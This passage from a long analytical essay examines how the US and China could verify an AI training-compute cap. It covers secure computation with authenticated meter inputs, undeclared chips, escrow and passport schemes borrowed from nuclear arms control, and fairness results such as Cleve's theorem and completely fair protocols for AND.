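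The states should therefore fix the threshold before either commits to its records, allow one run of the protocol per committed total, and limit the number of runs a year. If they later change the cap, the new figure should apply only to new training runs. The limit also has to cover related questions, because separate checks on a dozen data centres would reveal up to a dozen bits. Each state can enforce these rules itself by refusing to take part in any run that breaks them.

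The rule limits the number of bits revealed but not how useful they are, which depends on what the rival already knows. Rough guesses for GPT-6 Astra's training compute ran from 4 × 10²⁶ to 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If those were reliable limits, a check showing that the run was under a cap of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would shrink the uncertainty from a factor of four to a factor of 1.25. Daley also warns that a series of compliance reports could reveal the pace of a laboratory's experiments, especially when combined with satellite images and information about power use and hiring. The states could hide some of this pattern by running the check on fixed dates, whether or not either had trained anything.

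With these precautions, a one-bit answer is close to harmless. It doesn't show which state is ahead, the main worry in the 2016 forum debate. A rival would probably learn far more from the inspectors and meters that make the totals believable.

### Where the talks stand

No government has agreed to a compute cap with a rival, though the United States and China have agreed to talk. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI Safety Dialog* describes the planned discussions as one of the most important results of the two presidents' May 2026 summit in Beijing, but vulnerable to concerns over intent, access and verification. Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the first session took place shortly before the next summit, in Washington in September. President Trump was publicly rejecting such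 guardrails at the time.

The September summit produced a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to disclose. ABC News reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) that the summit produced no major breakthroughs. An incident channel needs no verification, because each government decides what to report.

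The leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control (Euronews, 2026, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). This agreement would be much harder to check than a compute cap because it concerns how officers make decisions, which leaves no trace as large as a training run.

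Researchers have gone further than their governments. On 24 November the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026), by Shih, Song and colleagues, a group of Chinese and Western authors. They discuss how to turn broad goals for governing AI into specific, checkable claims, and describe three approaches to verification: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. Judging by the names, zero-knowledge proofs would belong to the second, and network taps and secure chips to the third. Shih and colleagues consider the approaches complementary, say the mechanisms vary in maturity, and call for research that both countries can trust.

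Dong's *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, also shows Chinese interest in proofs. Dong writes that cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. Neither publication commits a government to anything, but both suggest that a proposal for cryptographic verification would have some informed readers in Beijing.

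### Building tools before there is a treaty

People who build verification tools accept much of this but think the tools should come first, because governments have little reason to negotiate over a limit if they can't tell whether it can be checked. Cankaya expects verifiability to largely decide which rules the US and China negotiate over. An article in Lawfare argues that privacy-preserving computation could let the two countries check each other's compliance with an AI treaty without revealing their secrets.

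Their case also rests on timing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that some of the research has to happen in sequence, so more money later could not make up for a late start. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a working proof system would take 36 months, and a government that wanted a cap after a sudden crisis could not wait that long. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) therefore recommends building an incomplete system now, with legal powers and precedents that would let governments close the gaps quickly once they had the will.

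The Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the verification system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Daley takes this as evidence that joint technical work can come before political agreement, though he thinks AI is advancing too quickly for such a long process. He wants short rounds of testing, which could begin unofficially, to find out what each system detects, what it leaks and how quickly it gives warning.

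Technical work can also become a way to avoid the harder political questions. The Carnegie Endowment (2010) observed that nuclear-armed states were willing to commission studies of verification but resisted assigning officials to the political and security issues. It speculated that governments were more comfortable with technical problems. People building verification tools also need answers to some of these political questions. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the engineering firm Amodo asks companies and governments which claims matter most, because some tools can check only one kind of claim.

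SIPRI's *The politics of verification*, a chapter written during the Cold War, argues that the most serious problems in verification are political, but that political progress can reverse almost overnight, while a technical problem stays solved. This is a good argument for starting technical work early, since a working protocol built while relations are bad would still be available when they improved.

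## Whether the numbers entered are true and complete

A two-party protocol can't check whether the totals entered are true, and neither could the honest clerk in the definition of secure computation. The protocol can reject a number in the wrong format, but it will accept a false number that is plausible. Zhang, Blanton and Bayatbabolghani (2017), in *Enforcing Input Correctness via Certification in Garbled Circuit Evaluation*, call this inability to check inputs the largest limitation of the standard security definitions.

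### From the meter to the protocol

The remedy is an authenticated input, which the protocol accepts only if a trusted source has signed it. No published design does this for a compute cap, but the standard parts suggest a chain of five links:

1. **Meter.** A device on or beside each chip counts its operations over a fixed period, say an hour.
2. **Signature.** The device signs the count, the time and the chip's serial number with a key that the owner can't read.
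3. **Log.** The state files the signed readings under the training runs they belong to.
4. **Commitment.** Every month the state publishes a commitment to the log.
5. **Check.** The protocol accepts a total only if it follows from the committed log, and then compares that same total with the cap.

The signature shows where a reading came from, and the commitment shows that nobody has changed it since. A commitment alone would not show that the reading was true. *Authenticated Private Set Intersection* (2025), a paper on finding the items that several secret lists have in common, uses Merkle trees to prevent each participant from changing its list after committing to it. In an older approach, an authority that everyone trusts signs the items. Rival states have no such authority, so they would need a meter that both accept, or readings countersigned by the other side's inspectors.

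The last link fails if a state can show the hash of one file and load another. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026) addresses this for inputs such as approved model weights. The program that loads the data hashes the exact bytes it passes on, instead of relying on a hash that the machine's operator declares.

### Checking inside the circuit or outside it

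Checking where a number came from takes far more computation than comparing it with a cap. *'Bristol Fashion' MPC Circuits*, by Archer, Arribas Abril and colleagues, lists 22,573 AND gates for one block of SHA-256. The extra work hardly matters for a single committed total, but hashing two logs of 10,000 lines each, with two 40-bit numbers per line, would take about 71 million AND gates. At the speed Reinhold and colleagues measured for software exploits, the hashing would take 45 minutes, on top of 42 minutes for the arithmetic.

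Signatures take much longer to check. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a circuit needs over 40 million gates to verify one RSA signature with a 1,024-bit key, and several times more for the longer keys now in use. If all of these were AND gates, verifying one signature would take about 26 minutes, and verifying the 20,000 signatures in the two logs would take almost a year. Malozemoff (2016), in *Efficient Secure Computation for Real-world Settings and Security Models*, gives a higher figure of more than 100 billion gates per signature. The two estimates probably assume different keys or methods, but by either one, checking thousands of signatures inside a circuit is impractical.

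Zhang and colleagues move most of the work to the signer. When the signer certifies a number, it also prepares hashed values that tie the certificate to the input of the party that garbles the circuit. The two parties then verify one ordinary signature and do some extra hashing, which adds little overhead to the protocol. The other party can use an earlier method, a zero-knowledge proof that the bits it enters into the oblivious transfer match a signed value. However, the signer's work grows with the number of times the owner may use the certificate. That would matter little in a treaty that allowed one protocol run per committed total, but the meters would have to be built to issue these unusual certificates.

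Malozemoff describes a more general method, developed with Katz and Wang, in which each input has to pass a test before the main computation starts:

f(x, y) = g(x, y) if f₁(x) and f₂(y) both pass, and no answer otherwise

Here g is the comparison with the cap, and f₁ and f₂ are the tests for A's and B's inputs. In the older defence against cheating, which uses many copies of the circuit, each copy would have to include both tests. Malozemoff's method garbles each test only once. A's test works like this:

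1. A commits to every bit of its total. B garbles the test and sends it to A.
2. A fetches the labels for its total by an oblivious transfer tied to those commitments, runs the test and gets an output label. It commits to this label without showing it.
3. B opens the garbled test, so A can see that it was the agreed one and not a circuit designed to leak the total.
4. A reveals the label. It could have obtained the label for "pass" only by entering a valid total.

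The commitments from the first step also bind A in the main computation, so it can't pass the test with one number and then enter another. Malozemoff estimates that this approach reduces communication by a factor of up to 80 and computation by a factor of up to 56. Authenticated garbling would gain less because it builds only one circuit.

A third approach is to check the signatures outside the protocol and prove that the signed data and the input are the same. *Compute, but Verify* (Dutta, Ganesh and colleagues, 2024) tested this with three parties and a table of 5,000 entries. The computation took 33 seconds without checks and 273 seconds with the signature checks inside it. Moving the checks outside added only 5.7 seconds to the 33. The method needs an honest majority, so two rivals couldn't use it as it stands, but they could also keep the signature checks out of the joint computation.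 Each state would prove in zero knowledge that its committed total was the sum of validly signed readings, and the joint computation would check only the commitment.

The cryptographic steps are therefore practical, but they can still produce a wrong answer if a meter's readings are false, if the states disagree about what to count, or if some chips are missing from the log.

### When the meter is wrong

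A signature proves that a meter issued a reading, but the meter may have miscounted. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms on a four-step scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative", and puts meters built into AI chips at the third step, "requires R&D". Nvidia's H100 already counts its operations, but Nvidia designed the counters for debugging, and the chip's firmware can access them. Ansari cites an estimate that governance-grade versions would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough.

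Ansari, like Shavit, argues that the meters don't have to be tamper-proof as long as tampering leaves evidence. Nuclear inspectors treat their seals and instruments the same way. A flaw introduced in the design or at the factory is more dangerous than tampering with individual chips, because it would affect every meter in a production run and all of their false readings would have valid signatures.

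Electricity records offer an independent check. An H100 in a data centre draws roughly a kilowatt, including its share of the server's power. If it performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second (40% of a peak of 10¹⁵), then 10²⁶ operations take 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 69 gigawatt-hours. If a site used 140 gigawatt-hours while its meters recorded 10²⁶ operations, its operator would need to explain the difference. But the chips might have been running less efficiently or doing other work, and Ansari found no published false-positive rate for detecting training from power use. The check might expose a meter that missed half of the operations, but probably not one that missed a tenth.

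### When the states disagree about what to count

Two states could trust every meter and still disagree about whether a model was within the cap. In this example with invented figures, the cap is 10²⁶ FLOP and a state builds a model in the following stages.

| Work | FLOP | Running total | Bit if counting stops here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6 × 10²⁵ | 6 × 10²⁵ | 1 |
| Updating the weights in reinforcement learning | 1 × 10²⁵ | 7 × 10²⁵ | 1 |
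| Generating the answers it learns from in reinforcement learning | 2 × 10²⁵ | 9 × 10²⁵ | 1 |
| Generating synthetic data with an older model | 2 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 0 |
| Training the older model | 5 × 10²⁵ | 1.6 × 10²⁶ | 0 |

Under the European Commission's guidelines, which count synthetic data but not parent models, this model's total would probably be 1.1 × 10²⁶, just over the cap. A state could report 7 × 10²⁵ from entirely genuine readings by counting only the operations that change the new model's weights.

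Reinforcement learning is hard to classify because the model produces answers, as it would for a customer, and then learns from them. Whether producing the answers counts as training or use depends on what happens to them afterwards. A meter counts the same operations either way, so the owner supplies the label in the log. Software can recognise AI training from signs such as power draw and network traffic, with 95% accuracy in one set of tests that Ansari cites. Those tests took place in cooperative data centres, and nobody has systematically measured how well the software detects training that the owner disguises.

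Ansari also summarises four ways in which a model can gain ability without a matching increase in its recorded training compute: fine-tuning an existing model, transferring skills from a larger one, enlarging a model after its first training run, and spending more compute when the model answers questions, which involves no training. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute used for pre-training, so it would almost never reach a compute threshold if counted separately.

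A treaty could avoid some of these disputes by adding up all the computation used on a family of related models, or by limiting a site's total operations whatever their purpose. A site-wide limit needs no labels but would also restrict ordinary commercial use. The states would have to choose a rule before the first commitment, because they couldn't use a log that doesn't record which runs are linked to settle a dispute about those links later.

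### The chips nobody declared

Now suppose that the meters are accurate and the definition is settled. At 10¹⁵ operations per second and 40% utilisation, one chip performs this many operations in 100 days:

10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 86,400 × 100 ≈ 3.5 × 10²¹

Dividing 10²⁶ by this figure gives about 29,000 chips. A state that left that many out of its declaration could reach the cap in 100 days and then exceed it, and every proof about its declared compute would still be true. Its signed readings would be genuine, its log would add up, and the joint computation would return a 1. The inspections in Shavit's scheme wouldn't find the run either, because inspectors choose chips from a register and would never select an unregistered one.

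The 29,000 chips are a small part of the world's stock. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips, of which Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think much of the remainder is traceable too, but that about a million chips would still be unaccounted for. The 29,000 would be about 3% of that million. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI has identified the facilities that house about 15% of the total, though it looked only for large ones.

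A lower cap makes the search much harder, because the violation needs fewer chips.

| Cap (FLOP) | Chips to reach it in 100 days | Approximate power | Chance of spotting the site from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 29 MW | Good, unless the state hides it |
| 10²⁵ | 2,900 | 2.9 MW | Poor |
| 10²⁴ | 290 | 0.3 MW | Very poor |

The power figures assume a kilowatt per chip, and the last column follows Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis. They find that satellites can reliably spot data centres above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s, mainly by their cooling equipment. In the study they rely on, image-recognition software found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. They caution that this is one study using public data, and that intelligence agencies may do better. But they can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if a state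 is trying to conceal them, and the 29,000 chips fall within that range. A state willing to wait could also use a smaller site, since 10,000 chips would reach 10²⁶ in about 290 days.

### How to look for missing chips

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into monitoring known facilities, tracking new chips and finding hidden ones. They reviewed eight proposals for international agreements and found that, overall, the proposals focused mainly on monitoring known facilities. They expect finding hidden chips to become impossible first as the cap falls, because the other two tasks concern chips that somebody already knows about.

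If a registry recorded every new chip from the factory to the data centre, the states would have to search only once, for chips made before the treaty. Ansari rates registries as near-term and customs data analysis as possible today. Tracking chips is easier because TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory they need, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Private matching of sales records could then show whether buyers had declared the chips that sellers had shipped.

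However, a registry works only if both states can trust the factories' records. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement. China makes some of its own AI chips, so unless American inspectors had access to Chinese factories, the registry would be least reliable for the chips that worried them most. Ansari adds that manufacturing may not stay so concentrated, and uses 2032 as a pessimistic date and 2036 as an optimistic date for the end of this advantage. If on-chip meters took eight years to develop and spread, they would arrive in 2034, between those dates.

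Ansari considers power monitoring ready for coarse detection. Data centres draw a high, steady load, but so do aluminium smelters, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines, so a list of 10-megawatt customers would only identify places to investigate. Utilities in the suspected country would also have to hand over their records, whereas satellite monitoring does not require their permission.

On-site inspections can establish what is in a building, and Ansari rates them as deployable now. They take a lot of labour, and inspectors need to know where to look. The other methods would have to identify suspected sites, and the treaty would have to give inspectors the right to visit them at short notice. Without that right, a state could respond to a well-founded suspicion by proving again that its declared chips were within the cap.

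### The escrow: a sealed list of sites

Nuclear arms control has a similar problem. A complete list of weapons sites is useful for verification, but it also gives an adversary a list of targets. Using North Korea as an example, Philippe, Glaser and Felten (2019) propose in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* that a state commit to the whole list at the start of negotiations and reveal it piece by piece.

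They lay a grid over the map, with lines one minute of latitude and longitude apart, which gives 151,200 points. Each point has its own leaf in a Merkle tree, containing a commitment to what is at that location, or to nothing if it is empty. North Korea publishes only the root of the tree, a number of 256 or 512 bits that would fit on a slip of paper. Later it can open the leaves one at a time. A leaf can also have several layers, so that North Korea can reveal the location first and the inventory only before an inspection.

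Inspections of revealed sites test whether the list is correct. To test whether it is complete, the United States can name the coordinates of a place it suspects. North Korea then has to open the leaf for those coordinates. If the site is listed, inspectors can visit it in its normal turn. If it isn't, they visit at once to see whether anything forbidden is there. North Korea doesn't know which places the United States will name, so leaving a site out risks detection from the first day.

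Data centres suit this design because they are large and don't move. A one-minute grid over a rectangle enclosing China would have about 8 million points, and the proof for one point would need only 24 hashes, less than a kilobyte. The number of sites depends on the cap. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Inspectors could manage the first group, but would need years to get through the second.

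The method applies less well to the contents of the buildings. Philippe and colleagues assume that the state freezes its inventory and agrees not to move items between sites, with satellites monitoring for movement. But chips are small, companies replace them every few years, and they give off no radiation that would reveal them at a border. An inventory also doesn't show what the chips computed, so inspectors could use the escrow to learn which meters to read but would still need the readings. The commitment, however good, also wouldn't reveal a site that nobody suspects.

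### The passport: a sealed history for each item

*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) describes a system that tracks individual warheads instead of sites. Whenever a warhead is moved, repaired or dismantled, its owner adds an entry to the warhead's "passport" with the time, place, status, operation and staff involved. Each entry also includes the hash of the previous one, linking the warhead's records in order. The owner sends its rival a commitment to the entry and a zero-knowledge proof that the change follows the treaty's rules, for example that a journey took a permitted length of time. At agreed intervals, the rival picks some commitments and asks to see particular fields. Until then, it can't tell which entries concern the same warhead or even how many warheads there are.

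The design allows for accidents. If a blizzard delays a train beyond the permitted time, the owner can't produce the usual proof, so it flags the entry as an exception and gives the reason. The rival either accepts the explanation or takes the matter to a joint commission. A compute treaty would need a similar procedure for broken meters and disputed labels.

Perry and Zhukov built a working prototype, and their team showed a proof of concept to the US State Department in 2023. Each proof took four minutes to prepare, about 33 minutes to generate, and less than 25 milliseconds to check. Recording one event a year for each of a million chips would keep about 70 machines like theirs running constantly, which a government could easily afford. Hourly meter readings from the same chips would need over 600,000 machines. The passport is therefore practical for recording where chips are, but meter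 readings would have to be batched or proved with a method that takes less computation.

Perry and Zhukov acknowledge that any such system depends on accurate data. For warheads, they rely on the inventory databases that the United States and Russia already keep for themselves. Each government has strong reasons to keep its database accurate, because terrorists could get hold of a lost warhead and a fake second set of books might contradict foreign intelligence. The incentive is weaker for chips. Cloud companies record chip-hours carefully because they bill for them, but a military cluster has no customers to bill, and losing track of a few hundred processors is only an accounting problem.

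Chips come from a small number of commercial factories, so inspectors could compare the number of passports with the number of chips produced. A rival has no such count for warheads built in secret decades ago. But the count would depend on the owner's word, as it does for warheads, if the chips were made before the registry began or in a factory that only one side can enter.

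## Why a party can leave with the answer, and when mathematics prevents it

Even if both states enter true and complete totals, one of them can learn the answer and stop before the other does. At the end of a garbled circuit, B holds the output label and A knows which answer each label stands for. If A has shared the meanings of the labels in advance, B reads the answer first and can keep it to itself. If not, B has to return the label, and A can read the answer without telling B. B can't lie about the result, because it holds only the label that the circuit produced and can't invent the other one, but it can stop without returning the label.

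A state's gain from stopping early depends on the two compliance bits. If both states complied, the one that decodes first can learn that its rival is within the cap and then stop, leaving the rival without the same assurance. A violator that entered its true total already knows the answer will be 0, but by stopping early it can keep the other state from learning it.

One state has to send the last message, and by then it has already received everything it is going to get. The states can't avoid this by exchanging their last messages at exactly the same moment, because each can wait for the other's to arrive. If they instead cut the answer into pieces and take turns sending them, one state is always a piece ahead.

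### Cleve's theorem on coin tosses

The classic proof that this problem has no general solution concerns a simpler task, in which two parties who don't trust each other toss a coin by exchanging messages. The simplest protocol works like the draw for random audits, but with single bits. A commits to a bit, B replies with a bit of its own, and A opens its commitment.

A knows the result one message before B does. Suppose A wants a 1. If the result is 0, A never opens its commitment, and B has to toss a coin by itself. A then gets a 1 in 75% of cases, with 50% coming from the original toss and 25% from B's replacement toss. B could refuse to accept any result after A quits, but then A could veto every toss it disliked. The theorem therefore concerns protocols in which the remaining party always ends up with a bit.

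Cleve (1986), in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips*, proved that every two-party protocol has this weakness to some degree. His proof follows the parties' fallbacks. A fallback is the bit that a party would output if the other went silent at that point. In a protocol of r rounds, with A sending first in each round, the parties can work out their fallbacks in this order:

b₀, a₁, b₁, a₂, …, aᵣ, bᵣ, aᵣ₊₁

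Here b₀ is what B outputs if A never sends anything, and a₁ is what A outputs if it never hears from B. The last two, bᵣ and aᵣ₊₁, are the outputs if neither party quits.

The parties work out b₀ and a₁ before any information has passed between them, so if both bits are fair, the two bits agree half the time. The two final outputs must always agree. Agreement between neighbouring fallbacks therefore has to rise from 50% to 100% over the chain's 2r steps.

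Suppose agreement rises when B's fallback changes from bᵢ₋₁ to bᵢ. A's current fallback, aᵢ, is then a better guide to what B will output after A's next message than to what B would output without it. A has learned something about the result that B hasn't, and it can use this to push B towards a 1:

1. A follows the protocol until it is about to send its message in round i, and works out aᵢ.
2. If aᵢ is 1, A sends the message and quits afterwards. B outputs bᵢ, which tends to match aᵢ.
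3. If aᵢ is 0, A quits at once. B outputs bᵢ₋₁, which has less to do with aᵢ.

A similar attack pushes B towards a 0. Together, the two attacks gain exactly as much as agreement rises at that step:

gain towards 1 + gain towards 0 = Pr[aᵢ = bᵢ] − Pr[aᵢ = bᵢ₋₁]

B has matching attacks for the steps at which A's fallback changes. When Cleve added up all 4r attacks, the terms in the middle cancelled and left only the total rise, which is one half. He added one more attack, quitting at the very start, to cover the case in which b₀ is itself biased. At least one of the 4r + 1 attacks must do as well as the average, so it shifts the coin by at least

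½ ÷ (4r + 1) = 1 ÷ (8r + 2)

For 100 rounds this is 1/802, so the attacker's preferred bit comes up at least 50.12% of the time. In the simple commitment protocol, the whole rise from 50% to 100% happens in one step, when A opens its commitment, so each of the two attacks on that step gains 25 percentage points.

A shift of an eighth of a percentage point is probably harmless for choosing audit sites. But cryptographers usually want an attacker's advantage to be too small ever to matter, and here it shrinks only in proportion to the number of rounds. To reduce it to one in a billion, the parties would need at least 125 million rounds. According to *On Fair Exchange, Fair Coins and Fair Sampling* (Agrawal and Prabhakaran, 2013), Moran, Naor and Segev later designed a protocol that comes within a factor of two of Cleve's bound. For 100 rounds, that would be a shift of about 1 in 400.

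The attacker runs the honest program, looks at its own fallback and decides whether to stop, so stronger encryption doesn't prevent the attack. Allowing the parties' outputs to disagree sometimes doesn't prevent it either. If the outputs agree with probability ½ + ε, some attack still biases the coin by at least ε ÷ (4r + 1). Cleve also extended the result to larger groups in which half the members may cheat.

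### Functions that escape the theorem

Two parties who could compute XOR with complete fairness could also toss a fair coin, because each could enter a random bit and use the output as the toss. Cleve's theorem rules out fair coin tossing between two parties, so it also rules out complete fairness for XOR. For about twenty years, cryptographers took the theorem to rule out complete fairness for every two-party function of any interest. Gordon and Katz (2009), in *Complete Fairness in Multi-party Computation without an Honest Majority*, describe this belief as mistaken folklore.

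Gordon, Hazay and colleagues (2008), in *Complete Fairness in Secure Two-Party Computation*, had disproved it the year before by constructing completely fair protocols for several functions, including AND and the millionaires' problem. They looked for a pattern called an embedded XOR. Write out a function as a table, with a row for each input of one party and a column for each input of the other. The table has an embedded XOR if it contains two rows and two columns whose four crossing points look like this:

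| | y₀ | y₁ |
|---|---|---|
| **x₀** | 0 | 1 |
| **x₁** | 1 | 0 |

An embedded XOR needs two rows that each have a 1 where the other has a 0. The table for AND has a single 1, so it can't contain this pattern. The table for "is x greater than y?" is larger, but its 1s form a staircase, in which each row has 1s everywhere the row above does, so it can't contain the pattern either. Gordon and colleagues proved that two parties can compute any function with complete fairness if its table has no embedded XOR and the number of possible inputs is small enough to go through one at a time.

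### The protocol for AND, message by message

The protocol begins with an ordinary joint computation, which guarantees only security with abort. This computation prepares two slots for each state, one containing the answer and one blank, and the state's own bit determines which is which. It then splits the contents of every slot into two random-looking shares and gives one share to each state, with tags that expose any tampering. A state that quits during this phase has only random strings, so it has learned nothing.

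The states then send each other the missing shares in four messages. Here a bit of 1 means "within the cap".

| Message | Who can now read the answer | What the other state outputs if the sender stops instead |
|---|---|---|
| 1. B to A | A, if A's bit is 0 | A outputs its own bit, as if B had entered 1 |
| 2. A to B | B, if B's bit is 1 | B outputs 0, as if A had entered 0 |
| 3. B to A | A, if A's bit is 1 | A outputs 1, unless it has already read a 0 |
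| 4. A to B | B, if B's bit is 0 | B outputs the answer it has already read, or 0 if it hasn't read one |

Suppose both states complied. Message 1 gives A a blank. Message 2 gives B the answer, 1, so B now knows that A complied, while A knows nothing about B. In a garbled circuit, B could quit at this point and leave A without the answer. Here, if B stops before message 3, A follows its instructions and outputs 1, the correct answer, so B gains nothing by leaving.

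Now suppose A wants to cheat. If its bit is 1, it can read the answer only after message 3. By then, a compliant B has had the answer since message 2, and a B that broke the cap will output 0, which is also correct. If A quits before message 2, B outputs 0, but A has seen only a blank. If A's own bit is 0, it already knew the answer would be 0, and B outputs 0 too.

The protocol works because the time at which a state learns the answer depends on its own secret bit. If one state quits, the other computes an answer from the bit that would have let the quitter read its result at that point. For AND, this always gives an output that the quitter could have caused by acting honestly. The remaining state always gets an output, a guarantee that Cohen and colleagues would class as full security and not just fairness.

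Gordon and colleagues' protocol for the millionaires' problem needs about one round for each possible input. Two states using it to learn which had used more compute would need about 1.5 × 10²⁶ rounds if each total could be any 87-bit number. They could instead sort their totals into 100 bands and compare the bands in 200 messages.

### A simple test for complete fairness

Gordon and colleagues also gave a second protocol that works for some functions that contain an embedded XOR. Their example adds a third row of 1s to the XOR table, so that one party has an input that always produces a 1. The preparatory phase secretly picks a round, giving each successive round a 1-in-5 chance of being chosen if no earlier one was. Before that round, each state receives answers computed from its own input and a random input in place of the other state's. From that round on, it receives the true answer.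 If one state quits, the other outputs the last value it received. A cheater would have to quit in exactly the right round to gain anything, and it can't tell which round that is. After 100 rounds, the chance that the secret round hasn't arrived is about 2 in 10 billion.

It took several more years to find out which functions allow complete fairness. *Full Characterization of Functions that Imply Fair Coin Tossing* (Asharov, Lindell and Rabin, 2013) identified the functions that two parties could use to toss a fair coin. These functions can't be computed with complete fairness, because Cleve's theorem rules out a fair coin toss. *Complete Characterization of Fairness in Secure Two-Party Computation of Boolean Functions* (Asharov, Beimel and colleagues, 2015) combined a new protocol with an impossibility result by Makriyannis, and settled the question for functions that give both parties the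 same one-bit answer.

The test multiplies each row of the function's table by a weight and adds up the results. The weights may be negative but must sum to 1. The parties can compute the function with complete fairness if and only if some choice of weights gives a row of all 0s or all 1s, or the same procedure applied to the columns gives a column of all 0s or all 1s.

AND passes because its first row is already all 0s and can have a weight of 1. XOR's rows are (0, 1) and (1, 0), which add up to (1 − w, w) with weights w and 1 − w. Those entries always sum to 1, but a row of 0s sums to 0 and a row of 1s sums to 2, so no w produces either row. XOR's columns give the same result.

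Asharov and colleagues also found that almost all functions fail the test when the two parties have the same number of possible inputs, and almost all pass when the numbers differ. AND is therefore an exception, because it passes even though each party has two possible inputs.

### Applying the test to a compute cap

Nobody appears to have applied these results to a training-compute cap, but doing so takes only a few steps. The table for the both-comply function has a row for every total that A might enter. Because the cap is public, the rows for totals within it are all identical, and the rows for totals above it contain only 0s. The columns follow the same pattern. Merging the duplicates leaves the table for AND, so the function passes the 2015 test and the 2008 protocol can compute it.

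The states can still enter full totals tied to committed logs. The preparatory phase is an ordinary joint computation, so it can check the commitments, compare each total with the cap and put the answer in the right slots. The exchange that follows still takes four messages.

A plain swap, in which each state receives the other's compliance bit, has no such escape. If two parties could swap bits with complete fairness, they could toss a fair coin by each entering a random bit and XORing it with the bit received. Agrawal and Prabhakaran treat the swap and XOR as equivalent, because a party that knows its own bit and the XOR can work out the other party's bit.

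They also proved that a fair swap is strictly harder than a fair coin toss. Even if the parties can use a perfectly fair coin throughout the protocol, an attacker can cause an error that shrinks no faster than one over the number of rounds. The states could therefore use a public beacon of random numbers to choose which sites to audit, but the beacon wouldn't let them swap their compliance bits fairly.

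| Function | Completely fair protocol? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Both complied (AND) | Yes | One row of the table is all 0s |
| Coin toss from two random bits (XOR) | No | Cleve's theorem |
| Swap of compliance bits | No | It would give a fair coin toss |
| Relative cap, in the example below | No | The weights can't sum to 1 |

More than two states can also compute AND with complete fairness. Gordon and Katz constructed a completely fair protocol for OR with any number of parties, and negating every input and the output turns OR into AND. The number of rounds grows in proportion to the number of states.

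A relative cap does worse on fairness. Suppose the cap is the earlier limit of 1.5 times the other state's total, and totals are whole numbers from 1 to 9, in units of 10²⁴ FLOP. Totals of 4 and 4 pass, as do 8 and 8, but 4 and 8 fail in either order, which is an embedded XOR. The complete table also fails the 2015 test. The rows for totals of 1, 2 and 6, each with weight 1, add up to a row of 1s, so their weights sum to 3. Because the table is symmetric, any other weights that give all 1s must also sum to 3, and any that give all 0s must sum to 0. Other ranges of totals would need their own check. This result is still a problem for supporters of joint computation, because complete fairness seems to be available for a fixed cap, which separate proofs can handle, but not for this relative cap, which needs a joint computation.

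### When a state can't choose its input

The result for AND depends on what the remaining state may assume about the one that quit. The honest clerk has to accept any input, true or false. *Secure Multiparty Computation with Partial Fairness* (Beimel, Omri and Orlov, 2018) uses a version in which a party may also submit nothing, and the clerk then picks an input at random. Asharov and colleagues explain that their proofs work because an attacker in the ideal world can manipulate the honest party's output by choosing what to submit.

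The AND protocol relies on the same freedom. If B stops responding before message 3, a compliant A outputs 1 even when B has broken the cap. By the usual definition this is harmless, because B could have produced the same output by entering a 1.

A treaty would require authenticated inputs, so B couldn't enter a 1 if it had broken the cap. But it could still make A output 1 by quitting. A would notice that B had quit, but couldn't tell whether B had complied and left after reading the answer, or had broken the cap and never meant to finish. An output of 1 would therefore not be evidence that B had complied.

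Small changes to the rules don't help. If the states exchange roles, A rather than B can pass by quitting. Counting silence as compliance only after B has sent message 1 also fails, because a violator can send that message too, and its share looks random whatever the answer is.

No published source appears to settle whether AND can still be computed with complete fairness when the inputs are authenticated. Going through the four messages suggests that it can, in a formal sense, if the treaty counts A's silence as a violation and B's silence as compliance. An honest clerk applying the same rule would then give the same outputs. But A would be very unlikely to sign a treaty that let B pass every check by quitting the protocol.

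Suppose instead that silence never counts as compliance, for either state, and that neither may output 1 unless the other really holds an authenticated 1. An argument like Cleve's then suggests that complete fairness is impossible:

1. Both states have complied, but before the first message neither has any evidence of this. Each state's fallback must be 0, because the other might be a violator.
2. If nobody quits, both states output 1 at the end.
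3. Messages arrive one at a time, so one state's fallback changes to 1 while the other's is still 0.
4. That state now knows that its rival complied, because against a violator its fallback would have stayed at 0. If it quits, its rival outputs 0.

In every run, one of the two states must learn the answer first, so at least one of them can expect to be able to leave with the answer before the other has it in half of all runs or more. Extra rounds reduce the attacker's advantage in a coin toss, but they do so here only if the states accept some risk of outputting 1 when the other is a violator.

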